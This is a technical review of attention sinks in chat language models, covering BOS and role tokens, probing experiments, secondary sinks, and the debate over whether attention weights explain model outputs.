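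Averaging over query positions makes comparisons even harder, because early positions can attend to only a few tokens. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026), a study of compressed models, leaves that weight out of its sink score. Measuring only at the last prompt position avoids both problems.

Other sinks can also distort the comparison. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its weight to the first token and 0.4 to a line break in the template, and both have value vectors near zero. Its gate is 0.1, but an estimate from the first token's share alone would be 0.5. Fu and colleagues recommend identifying all tokens that have both high attention and a small value norm, and adding up their weights.

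None of these studies measured the first token's share at the last prompt position alone. Fu and colleagues averaged their gates over all tokens, and Sok and colleagues averaged over all query positions. SinkProbe also includes positions in the answer, which don't exist yet when the model computes its first reply token. The one measure that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested at the last position was the length of the head's output vector, and it ranked first in only one of their 14 models, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

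The missing measurement would take little extra compute. Fast attention code already computes the logarithm of the softmax denominator, as Fu and colleagues point out, so a researcher can recover $a_0$ for each head from just that number and the first token's score, without storing the other weights.

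## Whether the token or its position attracts the attention

In a Qwen prompt, the im_start marker opens a message and is also the first token. A large attention weight on it could come from its function or its position, and ordinary prompts can't show which. No published experiment appears to have separated the two for role tokens, but several have for BOS tokens, and their results support fairly clear predictions for most chat templates.

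### Moving the BOS token

Ruscio and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. They moved the BOS token from position 0 to position 8 in one condition and replaced it with a random uncommon token in another. For each position, they reported the sink score of the head that attended to it most. After the move, position 8 scored 0.92 in Llama and 0.94 in Mistral. When a random token replaced BOS, position 0 scored below 0.05 in Llama and below 0.40 in Mistral. They concluded that the sink follows the token, not the position.

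Two of Ruscio and colleagues' own results don't fit this well. In Llama, position 0 still scored 0.59 after they moved the BOS token. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, position 0 scored 1.00 with ordinary text. They describe the Qwen result as a fallback that occurs when no earlier token competes for the role.

Kiya and colleagues, in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, swapped the BOS token with the 16th token in 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens. They measured the sink rate at the usual threshold of 0.3:

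| Model | First token, normal order | First token, after the swap | BOS token, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

Many heads attended to the BOS token after it was moved, but in the Llama models most heads also kept an attention sink at the first position, whichever token was there. Kiya and colleagues concluded that the BOS token and the first position both contribute to the attention sinks.

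### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the metrics. A maximum over heads shows only that at least one head followed the BOS token. A head that gives position 8 an average of 0.92 can't give position 0 more than about 0.11 on average, so the 0.59 at position 0 must come from a different head. Some heads in Llama-3.2-1B therefore followed the BOS token while others kept attending to the first position, which is close to what Kiya and colleagues found.

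The sink rate is also biased toward the first token, because the first 15 tokens of each text can't attend to a BOS token that comes after them. If a head puts all of its weight on the first token at those positions, it passes the threshold with an average weight of only 0.09 on that token at the other 49. Some of the heads in the middle column may therefore switch mostly to the BOS token once it is available, and they would look like BOS heads at the last prompt position.

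The score below 0.05 for a random first token is harder to explain. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the BOS token from the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the sink rate at position 0 fell only from 90% to 79%. Their texts had at most 64 tokens, but the difference in length isn't enough to explain the gap. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so a head whose attention to the first token averages more than 0.3 over the first 64 tokens must average at least 0.075 over 256, even if it gives the first token no attention after the 64th. The choice of corpus is also an unlikely cause, because Gu and colleagues found almost no difference in sink rate across 17 kinds of text.

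The layer could be the cause. Peng and colleagues give the sink rate for all layers, then without the first layer, then without the first two. Subtracting gives the rates for the individual layers of Llama-3.2-1B:

| Layers | With BOS token | Without BOS token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 0% |
| Second | almost 100% | 0% |
| Third to last | 92% | 91% |

Without a BOS token, the sink is missing from the first two layers and then almost fully recovers. A measurement from one of those two layers could easily be below 0.05. Ruscio and colleagues define their score separately for each layer, but the table with these results doesn't show which layer was measured. If the low score came from one of the first two layers, the 0.59 would have to come from a later one. Until someone repeats the experiment layer by layer, Peng and Kiya's results are better evidence about Llama because they cover the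 whole model.

Mistral seems to be different. Peng and colleagues found that removing the BOS token lowered Mistral's sink rate from 87% to 2%, and Kiya and colleagues measured 3% without the token. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with sliding-window attention. In long texts, the first token falls outside the window, so training does little to reinforce a sink based on position, and the model relies on the BOS token's embedding (its starting vector) instead. They didn't train a model to test this explanation.

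### Training with and without a BOS token

Barbero and colleagues could control what their small models saw, because they trained them from scratch, on 30 billion tokens. Training sequences usually pack several documents together, so in some runs the researchers also stopped tokens from attending to other documents. These are the sink rates at the first token:

| Training | Tested with BOS first | Tested without BOS |
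|---|---|---|
| No BOS | 65% | 65% |
| BOS always first | 91% | 0.05% |
| No BOS, documents separated | – | 28% |
| BOS before each document, documents separated | 83% | 50% |
| BOS always first, documents separated | 91% | 0% |

(For the model in the top row, the end-of-sequence token took the place of BOS.)

A model trained with the same first token every time learns to depend on that token, while one trained with many different first tokens learns to use the position. The model in the fourth row is in between, probably because packing splits some documents, so it sometimes sees text that doesn't start with BOS. Llama 3 keeps most of its sinks without BOS, so it looks more like the models that learned to use the position, while Mistral looks more like those that always had BOS first.

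Peng and colleagues trained larger, billion-parameter models and found that a BOS token makes the sink form faster but isn't necessary for it. After 20 billion training tokens, the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without. After 100 billion, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without. They suggest that the sink forms more slowly when the first token varies because the model also has to use that position to predict the second token, and this prediction is different for every first token.

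A fixed token can also become the attention sink in place of the first token if it is close enough to the start. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted the same mask token at a chosen position throughout training. At position 2, the mask token drew attention away from the first token. When it was about 16 or more tokens from the start, the first token was the sink instead.

This last result matters for role tokens because a chat template also puts the same token in the same place every time. But chat training is much shorter than pre-training, and Gu and colleagues found that it barely changes the sink rate.

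### How early layers recognize the first position

To use the first position as a sink, a model has to identify it. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. Using texts without a BOS token, Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. The sink rate stayed at 93% in Llama-2-7B and fell only from 82% to 79% in Qwen2-7B. These models apparently don't identify the first token by the rotation of its key.

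The first token is also the only one that has to give itself all of its attention. Kiya and colleagues made the 16th token do the same:

| Model | Sink rate at the 16th token, normal | Sink rate when it attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 15% |

Making this change in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect, while making it in middle or late layers had almost no effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, got the same result in Llama-2-7B by blocking the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens. A token that is neither first nor a BOS token can therefore become a sink, as long as it receives no information from other tokens in the early layers.

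Later components can detect such a token because averaging changes the attention output everywhere else. Peng and colleagues use a simplified model in which every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a shared direction. If a position gives weights $p_i$ to the tokens it can attend to, the expected squared length of its attention output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2=\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

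The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so its output has length 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, a position that attends evenly to 22 tokens has an output of length 0.53, because the parts of the value vectors that differ from token to token mostly cancel, leaving the shared part.

Length alone would be a poor way to distinguish the first two positions. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, measured lengths fall from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.59 at position 64, but the length at position 1 is still 0.82. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lengths at the first two positions are 1.04 and 1.03.

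An experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues also counts against length. A token became a sink when they scaled up only the difference between its attention output and the average value vector, but not when they scaled up the whole output. Becoming a sink therefore seems to depend on how far the output lies from the average. In Llama-2-7B, they traced the next step to a few neurons in an early feed-forward network. One of them, neuron 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others, and its output goes mostly into a few dimensions. This produces the massive activations that later layers turn into a sink.

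Another check is to use a text that repeats a single token. Averaging the values of identical tokens changes nothing, and every position resembles the first. Gu and colleagues found that in such texts the sink rate at the first token drops to 0% in Llama and Mistral, because all the copies develop massive activations and share the attention. In GPT2-XL, the sink rate is still 62%.

GPT-2 can still identify the first token because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested the smallest GPT-2 on 300 texts of 40 tokens. The first token received an average attention weight of 0.563 from tokens in the second half of each text. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut this to 0.017. Setting the token's embedding to zero left it at 0.561, so the attention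 to the first token in GPT-2 depends almost entirely on its position.

But GPT-2's mechanism differs from Llama's. GPT-2's first feed-forward network turns the position vector into massive activations, which match a constant term in the queries. Removing that term lowered the attention weight to 0.251. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many models with sinks have no such term, so sinks must arise differently across architectures. GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about how a Qwen or Llama model would treat a role token.

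### What this means for each chat template

In Qwen, the im_start marker should be the attention sink because it comes first. Qwen2-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B both have strong sinks at position 0 on plain text without role markers, so position is enough to explain a large attention weight on the marker. The marker's function could still raise or lower that weight, but none of these experiments measured this.

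A Qwen prompt also contains a control, because the same marker opens each message. In the 22-token cat example, it is at positions 0, 10 and 19. If heads attend to the marker because it opens a message, positions 10 and 19 should also receive large weights from the last prompt position. If they attend to it because it is the first token in the prompt, only position 0 should. The comparison isn't perfect, since position 19 is very close to the last prompt position and some heads favor nearby tokens.

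Some chat formats put a BOS token before im_start, as in the ChatML-style template shown in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The first token stands out because it can attend only to itself. In these formats, as in Llama 3 and Gemma, the role marker is at position 1 and can also attend to the BOS token, so the BOS token should receive most of the sink attention. Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) supports this, reporting that BOS attracts by far the most attention among the first few tokens.

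In contrast, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports that two chat-template tokens, at positions 1 and 2, are sinks alongside the BOS token in DeepSeek-14B, a Qwen model further trained on a DeepSeek model's reasoning. They appear in the same layer as the BOS sink and last as long. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen2.5 chat models had only one such sink per text, but they were run on text written by DeepSeek-14B, perhaps without their own templates.

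A doubled BOS token could explain part of this. Two identical tokens at the start have identical internal vectors, so both would become sinks. DeepSeek-14B averaged two of these early sinks per text on one dataset and three on another, which also suggests that the prompts may have differed in format. Alternatively, the model may have learned to use the role marker as an extra sink because it always appears in the same place. Neither explanation requires the model to attend to the speaker's role.

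If a program leaves out the BOS token, the effect should depend on the model. In Llama 3, the role marker would move to position 0 and should become the sink from the third layer on. In Mistral, the sink should mostly disappear. Gemma is harder to predict because Barbero and colleagues saw its attention become smoother without BOS but plotted only four heads.

### A test for role tokens

A direct test would edit the start of the prompt and measure the weights at the last prompt position, which none of these studies isolated. Four edits would distinguish the explanations:

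| Edit | If position decides | If the marker's function decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: replace the first im_start with an ordinary word | Position 0 keeps its weight | Position 0 loses its weight |
| Qwen: insert an ordinary word before im_start | The new word takes the weight | The weight follows im_start to position 1 |
| Llama 3: delete the BOS token | The role marker gains a large weight | The role marker's weight hardly changes |
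| Llama 3: swap the BOS token and the role marker | The role marker gains a large weight | The role marker's weight hardly changes |

Researchers should test deleting the BOS token separately from swapping it, because a BOS token at position 1 may keep some of the sink, as it did at the 16th token. They should also report each layer separately, since averaging over all layers would hide the loss of the sink in Llama's first two.

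These edits break the template, so the attention might change because the model is malfunctioning. Comparing prediction error before and after each edit would help rule this out. According to Peng and colleagues, removing BOS raised the error only from 3.22 to 3.32 in Llama-3.2-1B, but it nearly tripled the error in Barbero and colleagues' small models that always had BOS first. Making the same kind of edit to a later im_start marker would show how much of the change comes from damaging the template.

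To test whether the model responds to who is speaking, a researcher would leave the im_start marker where it is, change the word after it from "system" to "user", and check whether the attention weight on either token changes. Moving the marker can't test this, because every speaker's messages open with the same one.

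## Whether the first role token carries information about the prompt

The im_start marker at position 0 can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the prompt, including the role word and the user's question, can affect its internal vector in any layer. A head that attends to the marker therefore gets the same value vector from it for every prompt that uses the template, regardless of the attention weight.

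### Why position 0 is the same in every prompt

Ruscio and colleagues show that a layer's effect on position 0 comes down to

$$u=x_\ell+M_\ell\,x_\ell,\qquad x_{\ell+1}=F_\ell(u),$$

where $x_\ell$ is the vector at position 0 as it enters layer $\ell$, $M_\ell$ combines the layer's value and output matrices, and $F_\ell$ is the feed-forward step. The matrices are fixed after training, so the only input is the vector from the layer before. (The formula leaves out rescaling, but that also works on one position at a time.) Attention does change the vector, by adding a transformed copy of it, but it never brings in anything from another token.

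*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that training leads models to route "surplus or stabilizing information" through the first token because every later position can attend to it. That information can't come from the rest of the prompt.

Ruscio and colleagues tested eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, each starting with the BOS token. The vector at position 0 was identical across prompts at every layer they measured, while the vector at position 1 varied with the second token.

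The same reasoning applies to any position that comes after fixed text only. In the cat example, the three im_start markers can therefore hold very different things:

| Position | Token | What its vector can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | im_start | nothing that varies |
| 1 | "system" | which role comes first |
| 10 | im_start | the system message |
| 19 | im_start | the system message and the question |

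In Llama 3 and Gemma, the first role marker is at position 1, after only the BOS token, so its vector doesn't vary either. Gemma 3's first role word is also constant, because it is always "user".

The attention weight on the first role token can vary with the rest of the prompt, and later layers could use that variation. The token supplies only a fixed value vector, which the weight multiplies.

### Topic and identity probes

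A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a model's internal vectors. Ruscio and colleagues trained probes to tell which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about, using 64 passages. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. In Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy was 0.219 at the positions that received the most attention, which had sink scores of 0.95 to 0.99 in the strongest head. In Mistral, the highest accuracy was about 0.40 to 0.42, at positions with sink scores no higher than 0.007 in any head.

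With only 64 passages, such a score can vary by about 0.05 in either direction by chance, so 0.219 is no different from guessing. The higher scores could also be due to chance if the researchers picked those positions as the best of the thousands of combinations of position and layer, because some combinations would reach 0.4 by luck.

The paper also reports position 0 probe scores of 0.31 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 for Mistral. The vector there is identical for every passage, so these scores can't reflect the topic and suggest that the probe is noisy. Qwen's score of 0.36 may partly reflect the topic, because its passages had no BOS token and the first word may hint at the topic. A chat template removes that hint by putting im_start first. For position 0, the argument from the causal mask is therefore much stronger evidence than the probe.

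In a second probe, Ruscio and colleagues tested whether heads pass on the identity of the first token. They ran Qwen-2.5-3B on 300 prompts that differed only in their first token, and recorded the output at position 64 of the heads that attended most to that token. In three heads in layer 5, the first token's identity explained 91%, 86% and 17% of the variance along the output's main direction of variation. The results from deeper heads were unusable.

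The 91% partly reflects the experiment's design. The prompts differed only in their first token, so any change in the output had to come from that token, directly or through the tokens after it. The figure also doesn't measure how large the change was relative to the whole output. The change may have been small, since massive activations almost erase the differences between first tokens.

In practice, the models differ in which token is at position 0. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 10% of heads that attended most to the BOS token produced similar outputs for different passages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for the 10% that attended to it least. In Qwen the figures were 0.40 and 0.49, so the heads that attended most to position 0 were no more consistent than those that attended to it least. These passages had no chat template. With one, Qwen should look more like Llama,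 because im_start would always come first.

### Catch, tag, release

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) argues that attention sinks carry information because they let the model mark a group of tokens in three steps.

1. Catch: a run of tokens attends strongly to the same sink.
2. Tag: the head adds the sink's value vector to each of them, so they all now share a component.
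3. Release: the tokens go on to deeper layers, which can use the shared component to pick out the group.

Zhang and colleagues' simplest case is a two-layer attention model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the input 4, 8, separator, 3, 5, the answer is 4. In the first layer, 3 and 5 attend to the separator and pick up its tag. The numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so they stay untagged. In the second layer, the last position divides its attention evenly among the tagged tokens and outputs their average. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any sequence of numbers as the tag grows without limit.

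The separator starts with the same vector in every sequence and contains none of the numbers. The useful information is which tokens carry the tag. A constant token can therefore help a model track structure, which the idle-head account tends to leave out.

In a real model, Phi-3 Medium, they found two sinks in one head of layer 3. Tokens clustered according to which sink they had attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. They also compared ways to halve the model's size. As the prompt included more worked examples, two methods that lost some of the sinks fell further behind a third that kept them. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the lost sinks may not have caused the widening gap.

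Zhang and colleagues offer their account mainly for sinks that appear later and depend on the text. They think earlier explanations, such as heads switching off, are right about the first token. A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, likewise calls the first token a prompt-independent sink and punctuation a prompt-dependent one. In a chat prompt, the im_start markers at positions 10 and 19 seem better suited to act as separators than the one at position 0. Only the tokens after a later marker can attend to it, so its tag could distinguish one message from the previous ones.

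### Structured sinks in models of video and sound

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) poses a stronger challenge because the sinks it covers include the first token. Yoo, Jang and Chung worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes in video, audio and text. They found that the sink's key and value vectors were short but not uniformly close to zero, and they argue that the value vector acts as a bias shared by all tokens.

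Two experiments show that the sink affects accuracy. Removing one head with a sink score of 0.78 lowered accuracy on a test of audio and video hallucinations by 3.9%, while removing another with a score of 0.76 raised it by 1.4%. Setting the largest number in the sink's key to zero removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy on DailyOmni, a video question-answering test, from 54.1% to 48.6%. In a second model, accuracy fell from 51.7% to 37.8%.

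Both results could occur even if the sink carried no information about the video. Suppressing the sink's key shifts its attention weight to other tokens, and the same shift ruined Llama-2's performance when Xiao and colleagues deleted the first tokens. A shared bias at position 0 is the same vector for every input, so the model can depend on it even though it carries no information about any particular input.

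Yoo and colleagues also used the sink's query to score video and audio tokens and choose which to keep. Keeping only the top-scoring fifth in layer 5 raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.4%, whereas random pruning lowered it. They attribute this result to context that the sink has gathered by that layer. If the sink is the first token, it can't have gathered any context, and its query is the same for every video. More likely, this fixed query matches tokens that tend to be useful whatever the question.

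Their most direct test lifted the causal mask for sink tokens, from the layer where sinks emerge to the second-to-last layer, so that these tokens could attend to the rest of the input. The head outputs at the sink stayed nearly identical, and accuracy rose by at most 0.25 percentage points. This is probably because the sink tokens already had massive activations, and adding a vector of ordinary size to one many times longer barely changes its direction.

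### Template tokens as registers in an image generator

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* reports that in Qwen-Image, five chat template tokens receive 76% of the attention that image tokens give to text. This figure is for short prompts, which average about eight content tokens. On two sets of longer prompts, the shares were 29% and 36%.

The five tokens at the end of the template close the user's message and open the reply, like positions 17 to 21 in the cat example. The closing im_end marker gets the most attention of the five. Qwen-Image discards the opening part of the template before the text reaches the image generator, so the generator doesn't receive the first role token.

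These later tokens end up holding content. The researchers ran the generator on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied what the attention heads computed in the banana run into the apple run, a few heads at a time. They started with the heads that attended least to the prompt's words, and had to copy only about 18% of the 1,440 heads before the apple became a banana. The apple remained intact when they blocked the template tokens from attending to the prompt's words, but it disappeared within two layers when they blocked those tokens from attending to the image. The content apparently passes from the prompt to the image in the first layer, and from the image to the template tokens in the second.

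That route depends on an image generator's attention, which has no causal mask, so text and image tokens can attend to each other in both directions. In a chat model, the causal mask prevents the im_start marker at position 0 from attending to any later token. The markers at the end of the prompt can attend to everything before them, and the last prompt position has to gather enough information to predict the reply. A head that puts a high weight on a late template token could therefore be collecting a summary of the question.

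But a token that can gather content may still hold little of it. Qwen-Image's text encoder is a language model, and the five template tokens come after the whole prompt. Researchers replaced the encoded vectors of these tokens with an average over 100 other prompts, and the images were nearly the same as the originals, with a median similarity of 0.99. The prompt's words were still available, so this shows only that the template tokens added little to them.

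### Secondary sinks

Some sinks form only in the middle layers, at positions that have already attended to a lot of text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* calls these secondary sinks. Unlike primary sinks, which appear in the same early layer as the BOS sink and last as long, they behave like ordinary tokens until they form. They then receive a smaller but substantial share of attention and last for 2 to 22 layers.

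In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of one piece of reasoning become secondary sinks in layer 22. The feed-forward network in that layer turns their vectors toward the BOS token's vector and lengthens them. The longer the resulting vector, the more attention the token receives and the more layers it remains a sink for. Attention to the BOS token is weakest at about the depth where secondary sinks appear, so they may partly compensate for that drop.

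The researchers found secondary sinks in several generations of Qwen models, including Qwen3, but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. These sinks usually form on tokens with little meaning of their own. Whether such a token becomes a sink seems to depend on earlier processing, since the tokens that later become sinks already form a separate cluster by layer 19.

Secondary sinks could hold some information about the text. The study counts a token as a sink if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token's vector. At 0.95, the part perpendicular to the BOS vector is 31% as long as the whole vector, which leaves room for such information. The study doesn't test whether models use that room, and it leaves the effect on generated text as an open question.

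By contrast, the two template tokens that act as primary sinks in DeepSeek-14B, at positions 1 and 2, are as constant as the BOS token as long as the template's opening is fixed. For the first reply token, secondary sinks matter mainly as a possible confound in long prompts. An average over middle layers may show less weight on the first token because some of it has moved to the secondary sinks.

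### Writing the prompt into the first token

If the first token normally carries no information about the prompt, adding some should make a measurable difference. *BOS Summary* does this by removing the causal mask for position 0 in a single layer while the model processes the prompt. The first token can then attend to the whole prompt, and later layers can use the information it gathers.

To see what information the first token's vector held, the researchers took 500 inputs and tried to match each first-token vector to its input by comparing it with the average of each input's other vectors. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. With the mask lifted, the match was correct for up to 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B. With the mask in place, the first token's vector was almost the same for every input.

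These measurements are among the few that probably concern the first role token. The paper calls the first token BOS, but it passes image questions through each model's chat template, and Qwen's template starts with im_start. In Qwen3-VL, lifting the mask cut the first token's share of attention by 52 percentage points, so its share must have been at least 52% before. That attention was measured while the model processed the prompt, and the figure doesn't isolate the last prompt position.

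Attention to the first token fell in all five settings tested, though by only 2 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the attention it lost went to image tokens in the Gemma models and to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL. The tests on the 16th token suggested that a token becomes a sink by receiving nothing from other tokens in the early layers. If so, attention to the first token may have fallen because the mask was lifted early enough for it to receive input from them. Yoo and colleagues lifted the mask only after the sink had formed, which may be why they saw so little change.

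*SINKTRACK* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested several ways of writing features of the prompt or image into the first token. Overwriting the token's value vector with an average of these features made the model produce meaningless text. The ordinary value vector may carry no information about the prompt, but the model needs it to produce meaningful text. Blending the features into the token's internal vector worked, and so did the final method, SinkTrack, which in every fifth layer lets the first token attend to the features.

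The reported gains from SinkTrack are large but depend on the comparison. Here are the accuracies on M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test:

| Model, test and source | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | SinkTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, M3CoT, Liu and colleagues | 39.2% | 44.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, M3CoT, *BOS Summary* | 47.2% | 63.0% | 62.7% |
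| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD2.0, Liu and colleagues | 78.7% | 58.2% | 79.8% |

SinkTrack's gain on M3CoT disappeared when *BOS Summary* repeated the comparison and got a much higher score from step-by-step prompting alone. In the same comparison, *BOS Summary* reports 65.1% for its own method, about two points above step-by-step prompting. On SQuAD2.0, SinkTrack beat direct answering by about one point. Models can apparently make some use of prompt content at position 0, but they perform nearly as well without it.

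Unlike *BOS Summary*, SinkTrack barely changed the attention weights. Liu and colleagues plotted the attention weight from newly generated tokens to the first token, with and without the added content, and the two curves were almost identical. But the first token's value vector had changed considerably, so no one could have told from the weights alone whether that vector held a summary of the prompt or nothing about it.

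## Whether the attention weight shows what caused the first reply token

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Papers often printed heat maps that colored each word by its attention weight, as if the words with the most weight were responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if those words were responsible, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction.

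Jain and Wallace mostly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging movie reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient (how fast the output changes when the word's input changes), and compared the two rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. In simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected the difference arose because a recurrent network's vector for one word already contains information from the others, so a weight on that vector isn't a weight on the word alone.

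They then changed the weights and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model's rating was 0.01 with either set. The clearest exception was patients with diabetes, whose diagnosis can be settled by a few words. Different weights did change the prediction for them.

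Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, and that no trained model might ever produce them. They also pointed out that a second set of weights with the same result doesn't make the first set meaningless. They ran four tests of their own on similar recurrent networks:

1. They forced the weights to be equal. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by less than 0.01, so attention was hardly needed there and those datasets couldn't settle the dispute. On the diabetes data it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
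2. They trained eight models from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights for those texts less surprising.
3. They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. On movie reviews, one such model scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although its weights were almost as different as the measure allows.
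4. They froze the weights from each model and gave them to a simple network that sees every word in isolation, to test whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them.

The last test gave these F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
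| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter. But the third test also confirmed Jain and Wallace's main point by showing that two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain an output depends on whether the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its output, or only plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a person.

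Neither result transfers directly to chat models. A classifier with two labels reduces a text to one number, which many different weightings can produce. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with different attention for question answering and inference tasks, but the method didn't work. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the dispute was largely about encoder models used as classifiers. But Jain and Wallace's worry about mixed vectors is more serious in a chat model, which has dozens of attention layers instead of one.

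### Content that earlier layers have already moved

In the cat example, the last prompt position can get information about the question from the template tokens in between. A made-up model with two layers and one head per layer shows how little that position's own attention weights may then reveal. In this model, every token of "How are you?" holds 1 unit of the information that the user is greeting the model, every other token holds 0, and the heads pass this information on unchanged.

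1. In layer 1, the word "assistant" at position 20 gives 0.8 of its weight to the question and 0.2 to the im_start marker at position 0. It now holds 0.8 units. Every other position attends only to position 0 and gains nothing.
2. In layer 2, the line break at position 21 gives 0.90 of its weight to position 0, 0.08 to position 20 and 0.02 to the question. It receives 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.084 units.

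Position 0 gets 90% of position 21's attention but supplies none of the information there. All of that information comes from the question, which gets 2% of the attention. About three-quarters of the information arrives through the word "assistant".

Attention blocking can reveal the indirect route. The researcher sets the score of a chosen link to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight becomes exactly zero and the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. If the other scores stay the same, the example gives:

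| Blocked link | Units reaching position 21 | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 100% |
| Position 21 to the question | 0.065 | 78% |
| Position 20 to the question | 0.020 | 24% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Someone who blocked only the direct link would badly underestimate how much the reply depends on the question.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that chat models' safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in the template tokens between the user's instruction and the reply, which makes the models easier to attack. The first role token comes before the request, so it isn't one of these tokens.

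### Blocking links in real models

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found almost the same pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, a chat model that also takes images. They showed it a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt already contained "Answer:", so the last prompt position held a colon, not a template token. They then blocked attention to the word that named the shape and counted how many of the correct answers survived:

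| Positions blocked from attending to the shape word | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Last prompt position only | 99.7% |
| Tokens in between only | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |
| Both, but blocked from the word before it instead | 99.9% |

The question can't be answered without the shape word, yet the last position hardly needed to attend to it. Information from the image could also reach the last position by two routes, either directly or through the tokens between the shape word and the colon. When the researchers blocked the last position from attending to any of the image, 98.5% of answers were preserved, because information about the letter had already reached those tokens. When they blocked those tokens and 32 important heads at the last position, only 2.6% of answers were preserved.

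*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a less extreme case in another vision-language setting. Blocking direct attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. The paper attributes the small drop to punctuation and other tokens after the question that had already copied the question's content, and describes the drop as the contribution of the direct attention alone.

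Even when an attention link matters, its weight doesn't show whether the link makes a given token more or less likely. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for lists such as three cities in a country. They zeroed the attention from the last token to the country's name or to earlier answers, and measured how the feed-forward networks' support for each possible answer changed, but did not count how often the model's answer changed.

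With the link to the country in place, these networks gave more support to all three cities. In the late layers, attention to a city already on the list lowered the support for that city, so that the model wouldn't repeat it, and raised the support for new ones. A large weight on "Beijing" might therefore help the model say something other than "Beijing".

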